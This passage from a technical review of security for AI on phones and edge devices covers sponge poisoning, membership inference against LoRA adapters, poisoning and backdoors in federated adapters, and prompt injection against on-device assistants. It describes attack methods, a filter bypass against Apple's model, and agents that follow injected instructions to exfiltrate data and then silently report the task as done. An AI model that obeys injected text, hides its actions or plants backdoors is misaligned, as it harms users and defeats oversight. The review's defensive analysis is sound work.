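Sponge poisoning, the battery attack mentioned earlier, wastes energy without lengthening the output. The attacker alters some training examples so that the network produces fewer zeros. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers ran poisoned models on mobile processors with a continuous stream of inputs. Energy use and delay increased, but accuracy stayed the same.

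If 60 of 100 activations are zero, a chip that skips multiplications by zero performs 40 multiplications. If poisoning reduces the zeros to 50, the chip performs 50, or 25 percent more. A chip that never skips zeros performs 100 in both cases.

The result may not carry over to language models. Llama models use an activation function that rarely produces an exact zero, so the chip can skip few multiplications even before an attack. Fetching weights from memory also uses much of the energy needed to generate a token, and skipping a multiplication saves little if the chip has already fetched the weight.

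A limit on output length is the simplest defense against long answers, and it takes almost no computation. With a limit of 300 tokens, generating an email summary can use at most 600 joules under the same assumption. The limit has to include hidden reasoning and repeated attempts to use a tool, because these consume energy even if the user never sees them. It will occasionally cut off a useful answer, so the assistant should let the user ask for more. An output limit doesn't stop sponge poisoning, which increases the energy used per token. To detect that, a developer has to measure energy per token on the chips that customers use and compare it with that of a model from a trusted source.

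## Local fine-tuning and shared adapters

Sponge poisoning starts with altered training examples, so it matters wherever a device takes part in training. Phones mostly run models that someone else trained, but adapters make it practical for companies, and eventually individual users, to fine-tune them on their own data.

LoRA, the usual method, adds the product of its two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix W:

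W′ = W + α × B × A.

Here α is a fixed scaling factor, and the adapter's rank is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix at rank 8, training adjusts

8 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 49,152

values, about 0.5 percent of the number in W. Llama 3.2 3B has two matrices of this size in each of its 28 layers. Adapting all 56 takes 2.75 million values, or 5.5 MB at 16 bits.

LoRA also reduces the memory needed for training. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) lists the requirement for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as 60 GB for full fine-tuning at 16 bits, 16 GB with LoRA, and 6 GB with LoRA on a 4-bit copy of the model.

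A company may train a private adapter on its own records and install it on employees' laptops, but the adapter can reveal those records. A user may download an adapter that a stranger has published, and it can contain planted behavior. Federated fine-tuning, in which many devices train one adapter, each on its own data, and send a server only their changes to the weights, carries both risks.

### Working out who was in the training data

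Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained its adapter on the records of patients with one disease, correctly inferring that a person's record was included reveals that person's diagnosis.

The simplest version uses the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a text high probability. Models usually have a lower loss on texts they trained on, but also on any text that is easy to predict. Say the clinic's model has a loss of 0.8 on a stock phrase and 1.2 on a note about a patient, while the public base model has losses of 0.9 and 2.0. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by only 0.1 on the phrase but by 0.8 on the note, which points to the note as training data, even though the phrase has the lower loss. Attackers can usually make this comparison, because an adapter doesn't work without its base model and published adapters normally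 name it.

Ran and colleagues tested whether comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model helps an attacker identify training records. They used Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned for three passes through a set of medical exam questions. The comparison raised the best attack's AUC from 0.689 to 0.775. AUC is the probability that an attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training set, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. After ten passes, the best attacks had AUCs close to 1.

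*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that examines only the tokens the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. Training raises the correct token's probability at these positions but changes little where the model is already right. The attack measures how each correct token's log-probability differs between the base model and the fine-tuned model, then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data.

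The attack was tested on three models fine-tuned on news articles, using 10,000 training texts and 10,000 other texts. The table shows the percentage of training texts the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the other texts.

| Model | Full fine-tuning, 1% false positives | LoRA, 1% false positives | Full fine-tuning, 0.1% false positives | LoRA, 0.1% false positives |
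|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 82.6 | 1.5 | 33.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6 | 7.7 | 96.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0 | 17.6 | 98.1 | 4.3 |

False positives matter because most people an attacker checks were probably not in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 people were, the attack on the Llama-2 adapter would correctly identify about 18 of them at a 1 percent false positive rate and wrongly name 99 others. At a 0.1 percent rate, it would identify 4 and wrongly name 10. Against the fully fine-tuned model, the attack would identify 98 at the 0.1 percent rate and wrongly name 10, which is accurate enough for an attacker to act on.

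The result also depends on the type of text. With the same LoRA settings and a 1 percent false positive rate, the attack found 9.4 percent of encyclopedia texts and 46.7 percent of short news items.

### Whether small adapters leak more

Li and colleagues write that adapters increase the risk of membership inference because they concentrate what the model learned in a few weights. Huang, Li and colleagues add that an attacker can isolate these weights and reconstruct training text more easily than from a fully fine-tuned model. Neither group measured these effects. The isolation argument is also weak when the base model is public, because an attacker can subtract the base model's weights from those of a fully fine-tuned model to find everything that fine-tuning changed.

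Ilić and colleagues found the opposite in all three models, although they used only one LoRA setting. An adapter that has learned less will reveal less, so a fair comparison needs models that perform equally well. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B with several methods until the resulting models had similar losses on unseen text. Full fine-tuning changed a billion weights, training only the last layer changed 100 million, and LoRA changed one million.

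On chat dialogues and German encyclopedia articles, an attack that used the base model for comparison had an average AUC of 0.66 against LoRA, 0.96 against full fine-tuning and 0.97 against last-layer training. A stronger attacker, who could train a comparison model on similar data, reached 0.93 against LoRA and 1.00 against the other two. On texts that resembled the base model's training data, this attacker reached 1.00 against every method. LoRA therefore leaked either less than the other methods or the same amount. Last-layer training leaked about as much as full fine-tuning, although it trained only a tenth as many weights.

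Copying of training data shows a similar pattern. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and generated 1,000 texts with each. When every training text appeared 20 times, the smallest fully fine-tuned model paraphrased training material in more than half of its texts. The LoRA version copied almost nothing and did only slightly worse at the task. The models were not given the openings of training texts, so an attacker who knows how a record begins might extract more.

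Direct comparisons mostly find that LoRA leaks less training data than full fine-tuning, and an adapter's small size alone doesn't make it leak more. But a small adapter isn't necessarily safe, since 5.5 MB could hold roughly a million words of plain text. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorization grows with LoRA rank and then levels off.

Huang, Li and colleagues argue more convincingly that a single device has few, very specific texts, and that a model trained on them repeatedly will overfit. The main tests by Ran and colleagues and by Ilić and colleagues used 8,000 to 10,000 training texts, so an adapter trained on a few hundred messages from one phone could leak more than those tests showed.

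### Limiting what an adapter remembers

Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step, is a low-overhead defense. In Ran and colleagues' tests, a dropout rate of 95 percent lowered the best attack's AUC by up to 0.154 with little loss of performance, but performance suffered at 99 percent.

Choosing which matrices to adapt also helps. Training only the down-projection matrices, which shrink each layer's intermediate vectors back to normal length, lowered the attack's AUC on news texts from 0.765 to 0.585. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only about 1 percent.

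Differential privacy offers a guarantee rather than an observed improvement. During training, it limits how much any one record can change the weights, then adds noise. A smaller ε means stronger protection. On texts like those in pretraining, the average AUC of Marek and colleagues' stronger attack against LoRA fell from 1.00 without protection to 0.71 at ε = 8 and 0.52 at ε = 0.1.

They conclude that sensitive data needs an ε below 0.1, but some of their figures are hard to reconcile with the guarantee. If chance decides which records enter the training data, the AUC can't exceed

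e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε),

apart from a tiny allowance for failure. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.525, yet full fine-tuning averaged 0.75. On three of four data sets, its AUC was even slightly higher at 0.1 than at 8. The attack was probably detecting something other than leakage from the protected model, perhaps through the comparison model, which had trained on another part of the same data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how small ε must be.

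The evidence also conflicts on whether differential privacy makes models less useful. Marek and colleagues saw no noticeable drop in performance on unrelated texts after private training, whereas Ran and colleagues found that differential privacy did not both reduce the risk and keep the model useful. Developers also have to decide what counts as one record. If a fact appears in 20 of a user's messages and the guarantee covers single messages at ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the fact weakens to ε = 2. The fact can then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 7.4, rather than 1.1.

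A developer can check the finished adapter by planting artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and then running attacks that target them. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate canaries that suit the real data. Canaries contain nothing private, so developers can inspect them and insert them repeatedly. The audit should also report the worst cases, because a reassuring average can hide a few records that leak badly (Maricato, cited in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2026).

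### What a shared update reveals

In each round of federated fine-tuning, as *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes, the server sends the current adapter to the participating devices. The devices train it on their own data and return the updated weights, which the server averages. The users' texts never leave their devices, but the returned weights depend on those texts.

A small example shows how. A layer receives the vector (2, −1, 3) for one token, and training calls for its two outputs to change by 0.1 and −0.2. The update to the weights multiplies each desired change by the input, which gives the rows

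(0.2, −0.1, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.2, −0.6).

Both are multiples of the input vector. In the first layer of a Llama model, that vector depends only on the token, so a server with the public weights can look up the matching token.

Real updates mix many tokens and several training steps. The attacker therefore starts with a guessed text, calculates the update it would have caused, and changes the guess to reduce

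‖update from the guess − update received‖².

Huang, Li and colleagues write that this works much faster on LoRA updates because they are small, but they report no test. There is reason to doubt the claim, because at rank 8 the update to A has only eight rows. Each row is a mixture of the input vectors, and eight mixtures aren't enough to separate 100 tokens directly. A full update to the adapted weight matrix has 3,072 rows. An attacker can still combine evidence from many layers with knowledge of ordinary language, so a low rank doesn't guarantee privacy.

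### Poisoning a shared adapter

A hostile participant can plant a backdoor by training on examples that pair a trigger with harmful answers. In ordinary, centralized training, very few such examples are enough. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports that with 2 percent of the examples poisoned, three kinds of backdoor worked 85 to 89 percent of the time in a LoRA-tuned Llama 3.2 3B.

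Averaging dilutes such an attack. If one of 100 devices is hostile, its update counts for 1 percent. To compensate, it can send an update 100 times as large, but the server can easily spot that. Poisoned data spread across honest devices is harder to notice. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites federated experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which poisoning less than 10 percent of the training data, distributed among honest participants, produced a success rate above 85 percent. Existing defenses look for hostile participants, and these experiments had none. The 10 percent is a share of the data, so it doesn't show how many phones an attacker would have to control.

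In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a further vulnerability that is specific to LoRA. Devices submit the matrices A and B separately, and the server never checks their product, which is what changes the model. If each matrix were a single number, one honest device might send B = 2 and A = 0.1 and another B = 0.1 and A = 2, so both products would be 0.2. An attacker who sends B = 2 and A = 2 stays within the range of honest values for each matrix, but the product is 4. The researchers demonstrated the attack on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2 models and report that standard anomaly detectors missed it.

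The server can multiply the matrices before checking them. For a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix at rank 8, this takes about 75 million multiplications per device, which is little work for a server. But it still has to decide which products look suspicious, and differences between honest devices make that hard:

- **Data.** A nurse's phone produces an unusual update because her messages contain medical terms. A poisoned update may be no more unusual.
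- **Rank.** A weak phone may train at rank 4 and a strong one at rank 16, so the server can't compare their matrices entry by entry. Even at equal rank, doubling B and halving A gives the same adapter from different numbers.
- **Availability.** A phone that joins once a month has little history to compare with, and it may return an update based on an old version of the adapter. An attacker's new device looks much the same.

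Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that is less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median. If five phones propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 to one weight, the average is 0.3 and the median is 0.2. The median limits the fifth phone's influence whether it belongs to an attacker or a legitimate user with unusual data. As a result, the model serves unusual users worse, and an average accuracy score may not show it. An attacker with enough fake devices can still move the median.

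### When privacy hides the attacker

Secure aggregation hides each device's update from the server. Each pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel out when the server adds the updates together. For example, if two phones have updates of 5 and 3 and share the random number 17, one sends 5 + 17 = 22 and the other sends 3 − 17 = −14. The server learns only the sum, 8.

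If the server sees only the sum of all the phones' updates, it can't inspect individual updates for poison or take their median. One compromise is to divide 100 phones into ten groups and reveal a sum for each. The server can then reject a suspicious group, but this also discards the updates of up to nine honest phones, and each user's update is hidden in a sum of only ten updates instead of 100.

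Adding random numbers to 2.75 million values takes a phone very little time. Unreliable connections are a bigger problem. If the second phone goes offline before sending −14, the 17 stays in the total, and the remaining devices have to exchange more messages to remove it.

Differential privacy eases the conflict somewhat because it limits the length of each phone's update. If the limit is 1 and each phone applies it before masking, one participant among 100 can shift the average by at most about 0.02. An attacker who controls a phone will ignore the limit unless the phone has to prove, without revealing the update, that it complied. Even then, the attacker can push the average in the same direction round after round.

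*ProtegoFed* looks for poisoned examples rather than hostile devices, using differences between the gradients of clean and poisoned examples. If honest phones filtered their own data this way, the method would work alongside secure aggregation, but a hostile phone could skip the filtering.

### Adapters from strangers

Someone who publishes an adapter controls all of its training data and needs no access to the user's device. Ran and colleagues cite a count of more than 12,000 LoRA models on Hugging Face by the end of 2023, some of which were downloaded over 100,000 times a month. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* nevertheless found no earlier experimental study devoted to backdoors in publicly shared adapters.

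Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, and they can also miss harm that appears only when a user combines adapters. For example, a model might score "Sorry" at 1.0 and "Sure" at 0.5 as the first word of its reply. An adapter that adds 0.3 to "Sure" is harmless alone because "Sorry" still scores higher. Two such adapters together raise "Sure" to 1.1, and the model complies. A collection of 20 adapters has 190 possible pairs, so a publisher can't test every combination thoroughly.

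Merging adapters can also expose private data. *PermDoRA* (2026) tested merged adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found the standard merging method "uniformly vulnerable" to membership inference. It proposes a different method as protection.

Publishers can sign adapters the same way they sign model files. Checking a 5.5 MB adapter takes a few milliseconds at an assumed 1 GB per second. The signed record should also include the exact base model, its precision, the scaling factor and the source of the training data, because the same adapter can behave differently on a 16-bit model and a 4-bit copy. A signature lets a device maker block everything from a publisher caught planting a backdoor, but it doesn't show that an adapter is safe.

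### Refusals lost in training

An adapter can make a model less safe even if nobody intended harm. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning chat models on harmless instructions could make them comply with harmful requests more often. A plausible reason is that the responses in such training data nearly always start by helping, and whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its response.

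Li and colleagues warn that successive adapters can add to this loss while task performance stays stable. Unlike compression, which changes refusals once, local training may continue for as long as someone uses the device. Huang, Li and colleagues recommend limiting the number of training steps and periodically returning to the original safety training. LoRA makes returning easy because the base weights never change, so removing the adapter restores the original model. Keeping 30 earlier versions of the adapter would take only 165 MB.

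Deciding when to roll back an update requires a safety test after each one. On a phone, a test of 400 prompts with answers of up to 64 tokens would take about 21 minutes at 20 tokens per second. At the 2 joules per token assumed earlier, the test would use 51,200 joules, or 95 percent of a full battery. The phone could run the test while charging, or generate only the first eight tokens of each answer. The shorter test would use 12 percent of a battery but miss replies that turn harmful later. For a federated adapter, the server can run the test once for everyone.

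The test should compare the adapted model with the original rather than with the previous version. If each update lowers the refusal rate by 1 percentage point, a test against the previous version with a margin of error of 4 points will probably pass each update, even though the rate falls by 10 points over ten updates.

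## Prompt injection against assistants that run on the device

Prompt injection lets an attacker misuse a model without fine-tuning it to weaken its refusals. The attacker hides instructions in content the model reads. These instructions can make an assistant that only writes summaries mislead its user, and can make one that also operates apps send data, delete files or make payments.

### From an email to a stolen contact list

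Suppose a phone assistant can read email, open the contact list and send messages, and its user asks for a summary of the morning's email. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send the user's contacts to an outside address. The stranger can put the instruction in a hidden comment, so the user would not see it even after opening the email.

The user's request and the emails reach the model as one text, so it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's. If the model follows the attacker's passage, it generates a tool call, which is a short structured text that names an action and its details. The agent program carries out the call by opening the contact list and adding it to the model's input. The model then generates a second call that sends the list to the attacker, and afterward writes the summary.

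The user may not notice a successful attack. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) tried 43 attacks of this kind on GPT-5.6 Terra, a large cloud model. One succeeded, and the agent told the user only that it had completed the requested task.

The attacker needs the user's email address and a rough idea of what the assistant can do, but doesn't need access to the phone or the model file. Signatures and TEEs that protect the weights don't help, because the attack doesn't change the weights. Running the model locally doesn't keep the contacts on the phone either, because the mail app can still send messages. If the phone is offline, the outgoing email waits in the outbox until the phone reconnects.

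Several features of edge deployment could make prompt injection worse. The models are smaller, they can reach a phone's apps and sensors, and they may exchange requests with a cloud model. The phone has little memory for a second model that checks the first, and no provider watches for attacks while it is offline. Researchers have measured how small models respond to injected text, what that text can do through apps, and how local models handle requests from the cloud, but most of these tests did not use models running on phones. No one seems to have measured how the memory limit or the lack of monitoring affects attacks.

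### How small models respond

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands on a Linux computer. It used 40 tasks, such as fixing software and organizing files, and 56 attacks hidden in places like file names, documents and program output. Another language model judged whether the injected text had influenced the agent and whether the agent had completed its task. The table shows the results, in percentages, for four of the smaller models and, for comparison, GPT-5.

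| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9 | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 | 65.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 45.0 | 36.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.7 | 62.5 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 |

A model's size does not reliably predict how well it resists prompt injection. Llama-3.2-3B failed most of its tasks but still followed injected instructions in almost a third of the runs. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as part of the user's task and completed both.

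The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding assistants, only 22.4 percent still worked. The success rate could be different again for a phone assistant with a fixed set of tools.

Shaw's results show that measured attack success depends heavily on the scoring method. In Shaw's corrected test of Llama-3.1-8B, the agent opened the injected material in 41 of 43 cases and never carried out the attack. An earlier benchmark had reported a 62.8 percent attack success rate for the same model, but its software never delivered 39 of the 43 attack texts. It also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker intended, even if the user's task required that tool.

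Shaw's zero successes in 43 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8 percent. Nguyen and colleagues found a rate of 22 percent for the same model, but they used different tasks and attacks and a looser definition of success. Their judge counted any influence on the agent's actions or decisions, while Shaw counted only the specific action the attacker wanted.

Neither study let attackers revise their texts after a failure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that did. In it, 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 0.5 to 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The attackers could see the whole conversation but had to conceal the attack.

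An attacker who can try repeatedly may still succeed at such rates. If each attempt has an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 139 attempts give the attacker about even odds of succeeding at least once. If the edge model is public, the attacker can make those attempts on a private copy. None of these studies measured how much testing on a copy helps an attack on a victim's phone.

### Agents that operate a phone

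Some agents use a phone's apps much as a person would. They mainly read Android's accessibility data, a description of each screen that also helps people who can't see it. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, in 420 trials on real Android phones. In most trials, the injected text told the agent to abandon its task, look up the phone's build number in the settings and report it. The build number was a harmless stand-in for private data.

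The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent did so. The averages also cover other routes, including one unique to MobileRun.

| Location of the instruction | MobileRun with Gemma 4 31B | MobileRun with Qwen3.6 35B | Mobile-Use with Gemma 4 31B | Mobile-Use with Qwen3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80 | 25 | 80 | 0 |
| Web page | 95 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Text invisible to the user | 95 | 65 | 80 | 40 |
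| Shopping list in a notes app | 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Contact entry | 85 | 65 | 60 | 0 |
| Average of all routes | 82 | 54 | 75 | 15 |

Each Mobile-Use figure for a single route comes from five trials, so a zero is weak evidence of safety. Even in the safest combination, the agent took at least one unauthorized step in 27.5 percent of trials. Adding screenshots to MobileRun's accessibility data reduced attack success in three of four comparisons but raised it slightly in the fourth.

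These models have 31 and 35 billion parameters, which makes them too large for current phones, and the agents reached them through a separate connection. Deivasigamani and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks and did not report how often the agents completed their original tasks. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of how text reaches an agent through a phone's apps than of how often attacks would succeed against a 3-billion-parameter model.

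### Assistants that people already use

The best evidence about a small model in a finished product concerns the one built into Apple's phones and computers. Apple appears to filter both the model's input and its output. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes how researchers at RSAC, which runs a large security conference, got past both filters. They combined a computer-optimized string that makes the model follow an inserted instruction with a way of disguising forbidden text.

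RSAC's *Rotten Apples* reports 100 tests, each combining a randomly chosen task, a harmful sentence and an innocent paragraph from Wikipedia. The model produced the harmful sentence in 76 of them (95 percent confidence interval roughly 67 to 83 percent). The researchers had designed the attack around Apple's defenses, so this is a harder test of those defenses than a fixed list of attacks would be.

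RSAC counted an attack as successful if it made the model display harmful text. It argues that attackers could also use the method to misuse any data or functions an app gives the model, but it reports no test of this. The researchers told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released in March 2026. RSAC saw no sign of real attackers using the method and gives no success rate for the updated systems.

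Attacks on Google's Gemini assistant are clearer examples of harm through apps. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrates 14 attacks through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Some made Gemini stream the user's video through Zoom or send data out through a web browser. Servan (2026), in *Une faille de sécurité dans Google Gemini expose les utilisateurs Android*, reported in June that researchers at the security company SafeBreach had manipulated Gemini through Android notifications. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, names WhatsApp and Slack as apps that could deliver such notifications. Gemini relies largely on cloud models, so these cases don't show how well a local model would resist similar attacks.

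### When a cloud model asks the phone for data

In some systems, a cloud model plans the work and a small local model decides which private items it may use or change. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the local model can get this decision wrong even without an attacker.

In one task, the cloud model sent a request to delete ten old files, and the local model had to keep any file under a legal hold. Tian and colleagues compared two versions of the list. One included an earlier file whose hold the lawyers had lifted, so deleting it was correct. The other had an ordinary file in its place.

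Across three kinds of task, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly approved the restricted item in 1 percent of runs when it followed an ordinary item, but in 30 percent when it followed an item whose restriction no longer applied. The error rate rose for all 13 models. The smallest increase was 0.3 percentage points, and the largest was from 5.5 to 53 percent, for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning.

Repeating a request makes it more likely that the local model will approve it at least once. When the cloud model sent the same request in ten separate sessions, the most affected local model approved it at least once in about three quarters of cases. Someone who controlled the cloud model's requests could presumably repeat them on purpose, but Tian and colleagues did not test this.

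Writing each item's current status next to it removed at least 87 percent of the effect. A trained LoRA adapter raised the share of safe runs to nearly 100 percent without additional text or model calls. Rechecking each approval without the earlier history also helped, but each check required another model call.

### Asking a model to resist

Many defenses still depend on a model to recognize or ignore harmful text. Nguyen and colleagues compared several, using 20 attacks on tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defense, 58.2 percent of these attacks succeeded. Explicit warnings against following injected instructions lowered the rate to 14.3 percent, markers around untrusted text to 25.7 percent, and the separate checking models Qwen Guard and Llama Guard to about 44 percent.

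These gains can come with lower task completion, which fell for Gemma-3-12B by 16.9 percentage points with the warnings and 18.3 points with the markers. A checking model with 3 billion parameters would take another 1.6 GB at 4 bits, which few phones can spare for such a modest benefit.

*Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents* (2025) reports a larger improvement on mobile agents. Labels identifying who wrote each piece of text reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 75 to 7.1 percent and of another from 62.5 to 12.5 percent. But this defense still depends on the model following the labels. Nguyen and colleagues also used the same 20 attacks against every defense, so their figures don't show what happens when attackers adapt. Shaw cites research by Zhan and colleagues in which adapted attacks defeated eight defenses, succeeding more than 50 percent of the time.

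### Limiting what the assistant can do

A safer design assumes that the model will sometimes follow malicious instructions and limits the harm they can do. One way is to separate planning from reading. When a user asks for a summary of their emails, a planner that sees only this request sets the steps: read the emails, summarize them and display the result. A second run of the model reads the emails but can't call tools. Malicious text in an email can then corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step that opens the contacts.

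Both runs can use the same weights, but the extra run takes time, and a separate cache for 2,000 tokens of email would take about 0.23 GB of memory at 115 kilobytes per token. CaMeL, which Shaw considers the strongest design of this type, also tracks where each value came from, so the assistant can't silently send private data to an address taken from an email.

The larger drawback of strict separation is that it makes the assistant less useful. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, notes that agents often have to act on what they read, such as when they follow a configuration file. A user who asks the assistant to do whatever an email from the boss requests has given the email some authority. Strict separation would block that task, but relaxing it gives an attacker a chance to inject instructions.

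The agent program can limit permissions to the task in a similar way. For an email summary, it would let the model read email but not contacts. If the user asks to email a document to Anna, the program would allow one message, to Anna's address, with that document attached. Unrestricted access to the mail tool would let the model send the user's contacts elsewhere.

Shaw tested a simpler gate that enables only the tools a request seems to need. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the gate stopped the one attack that had succeeded without it. Llama-3.1-8B had already resisted every attack without the gate, and with it the model failed two of 12 harmless tasks instead of one. That sample is too small to establish how much the gate interferes with harmless tasks.

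Current phone permissions are often much broader. GSMinfo's *ШІ-агент Meta прочитав листування в Signal, до якого не мав доступу* describes a Reuters investigation in which Meta's Muse agent reminded a woman to answer a message in Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had never connected to it. Tests on Android showed that Muse could read Signal messages through its access to notifications. The same access would also have exposed the agent to injected text from any app that displays notifications, although nobody had attacked it in this case.

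Confirmation gives the user a chance to stop a dangerous action. The agent program should display the actual recipient and data from the tool call, because a misled model might describe the action falsely. The program should also control when confirmation is required, because a model following the attacker's instructions may not request it. A user who must confirm 40 actions a day will soon approve them without reading. Requiring confirmation only before data leaves the phone, money moves or files are deleted would be more manageable, but those tasks could no longer run unattended. Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend confirmation when an agent moves to an unrelated app, but they have not tested it.

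Logs can reveal an attack that the assistant didn't report, though they don't stop it. A useful log would include each tool call, its recipient, the source of the text that led to it and any approval by the user. The log takes little storage if it omits the full text, but even a list of recipients is private. Someone also has to examine the log, and the provider can't do that while the phone is offline. The log may still not reveal the cause, since in Tian and colleagues' experiments a correct decision led to a later mistake.

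### What AgenTEE isolates

A compromised operating system could switch off permission checks or alter logs. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the agent program, the model and outside apps in separate confidential virtual machines, each its own TEE. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which, unlike the older TrustZone, can create several large protected areas as needed.

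Each company checks an attestation from the virtual machine that will hold its component before sending its secrets, such as the weights or the developer's standing instructions. The virtual machines also attest to one another and exchange messages through protected shared memory.

No commercial hardware with this architecture was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype on a Radxa Rock 5B single-board computer. They compared AgenTEE's median time over nine queries with that of ordinary, separate processes. With Llama-3.2-1B at 4 bits, a chatbot answer took 289.6 seconds instead of 277.8, an increase of 4.2 percent. A travel planner took 485.2 seconds instead of 462.3, an increase of about 5 percent, although the paper's table gives 4.1. With GPT2-Medium, the increases were 5.1 percent for the chatbot and 4.2 percent for the planner.

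The overhead is small, but nearly five minutes for an answer is far too slow. The prototype had no protected access to an accelerator. Adding that access would speed up the calculations, and the isolation overhead could then become a larger share of the total time.

AgenTEE protects the standing instructions, weights and key-value cache from a compromised operating system, but not from physical attacks or side channels. The user's request and the final answer still pass through the ordinary operating system, which the design assumes the user can trust.

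These protections don't stop the model from following instructions hidden in the stranger's email. The mail app would deliver the email unaltered through a protected channel, and the genuine model could then follow those instructions. The contacts app would correctly confirm that the request came from the approved agent program. Every attestation would succeed even though the contact list was being sent off the phone. Abdollahi and colleagues report no prompt injection tests. Keeping the standing instructions secret may make it harder to tailor an attack. Developers could also enforce permissions where the virtual machines exchange messages. A rule there that blocks email to unapproved addresses could stop the theft even if the model had followed the attacker's instructions.
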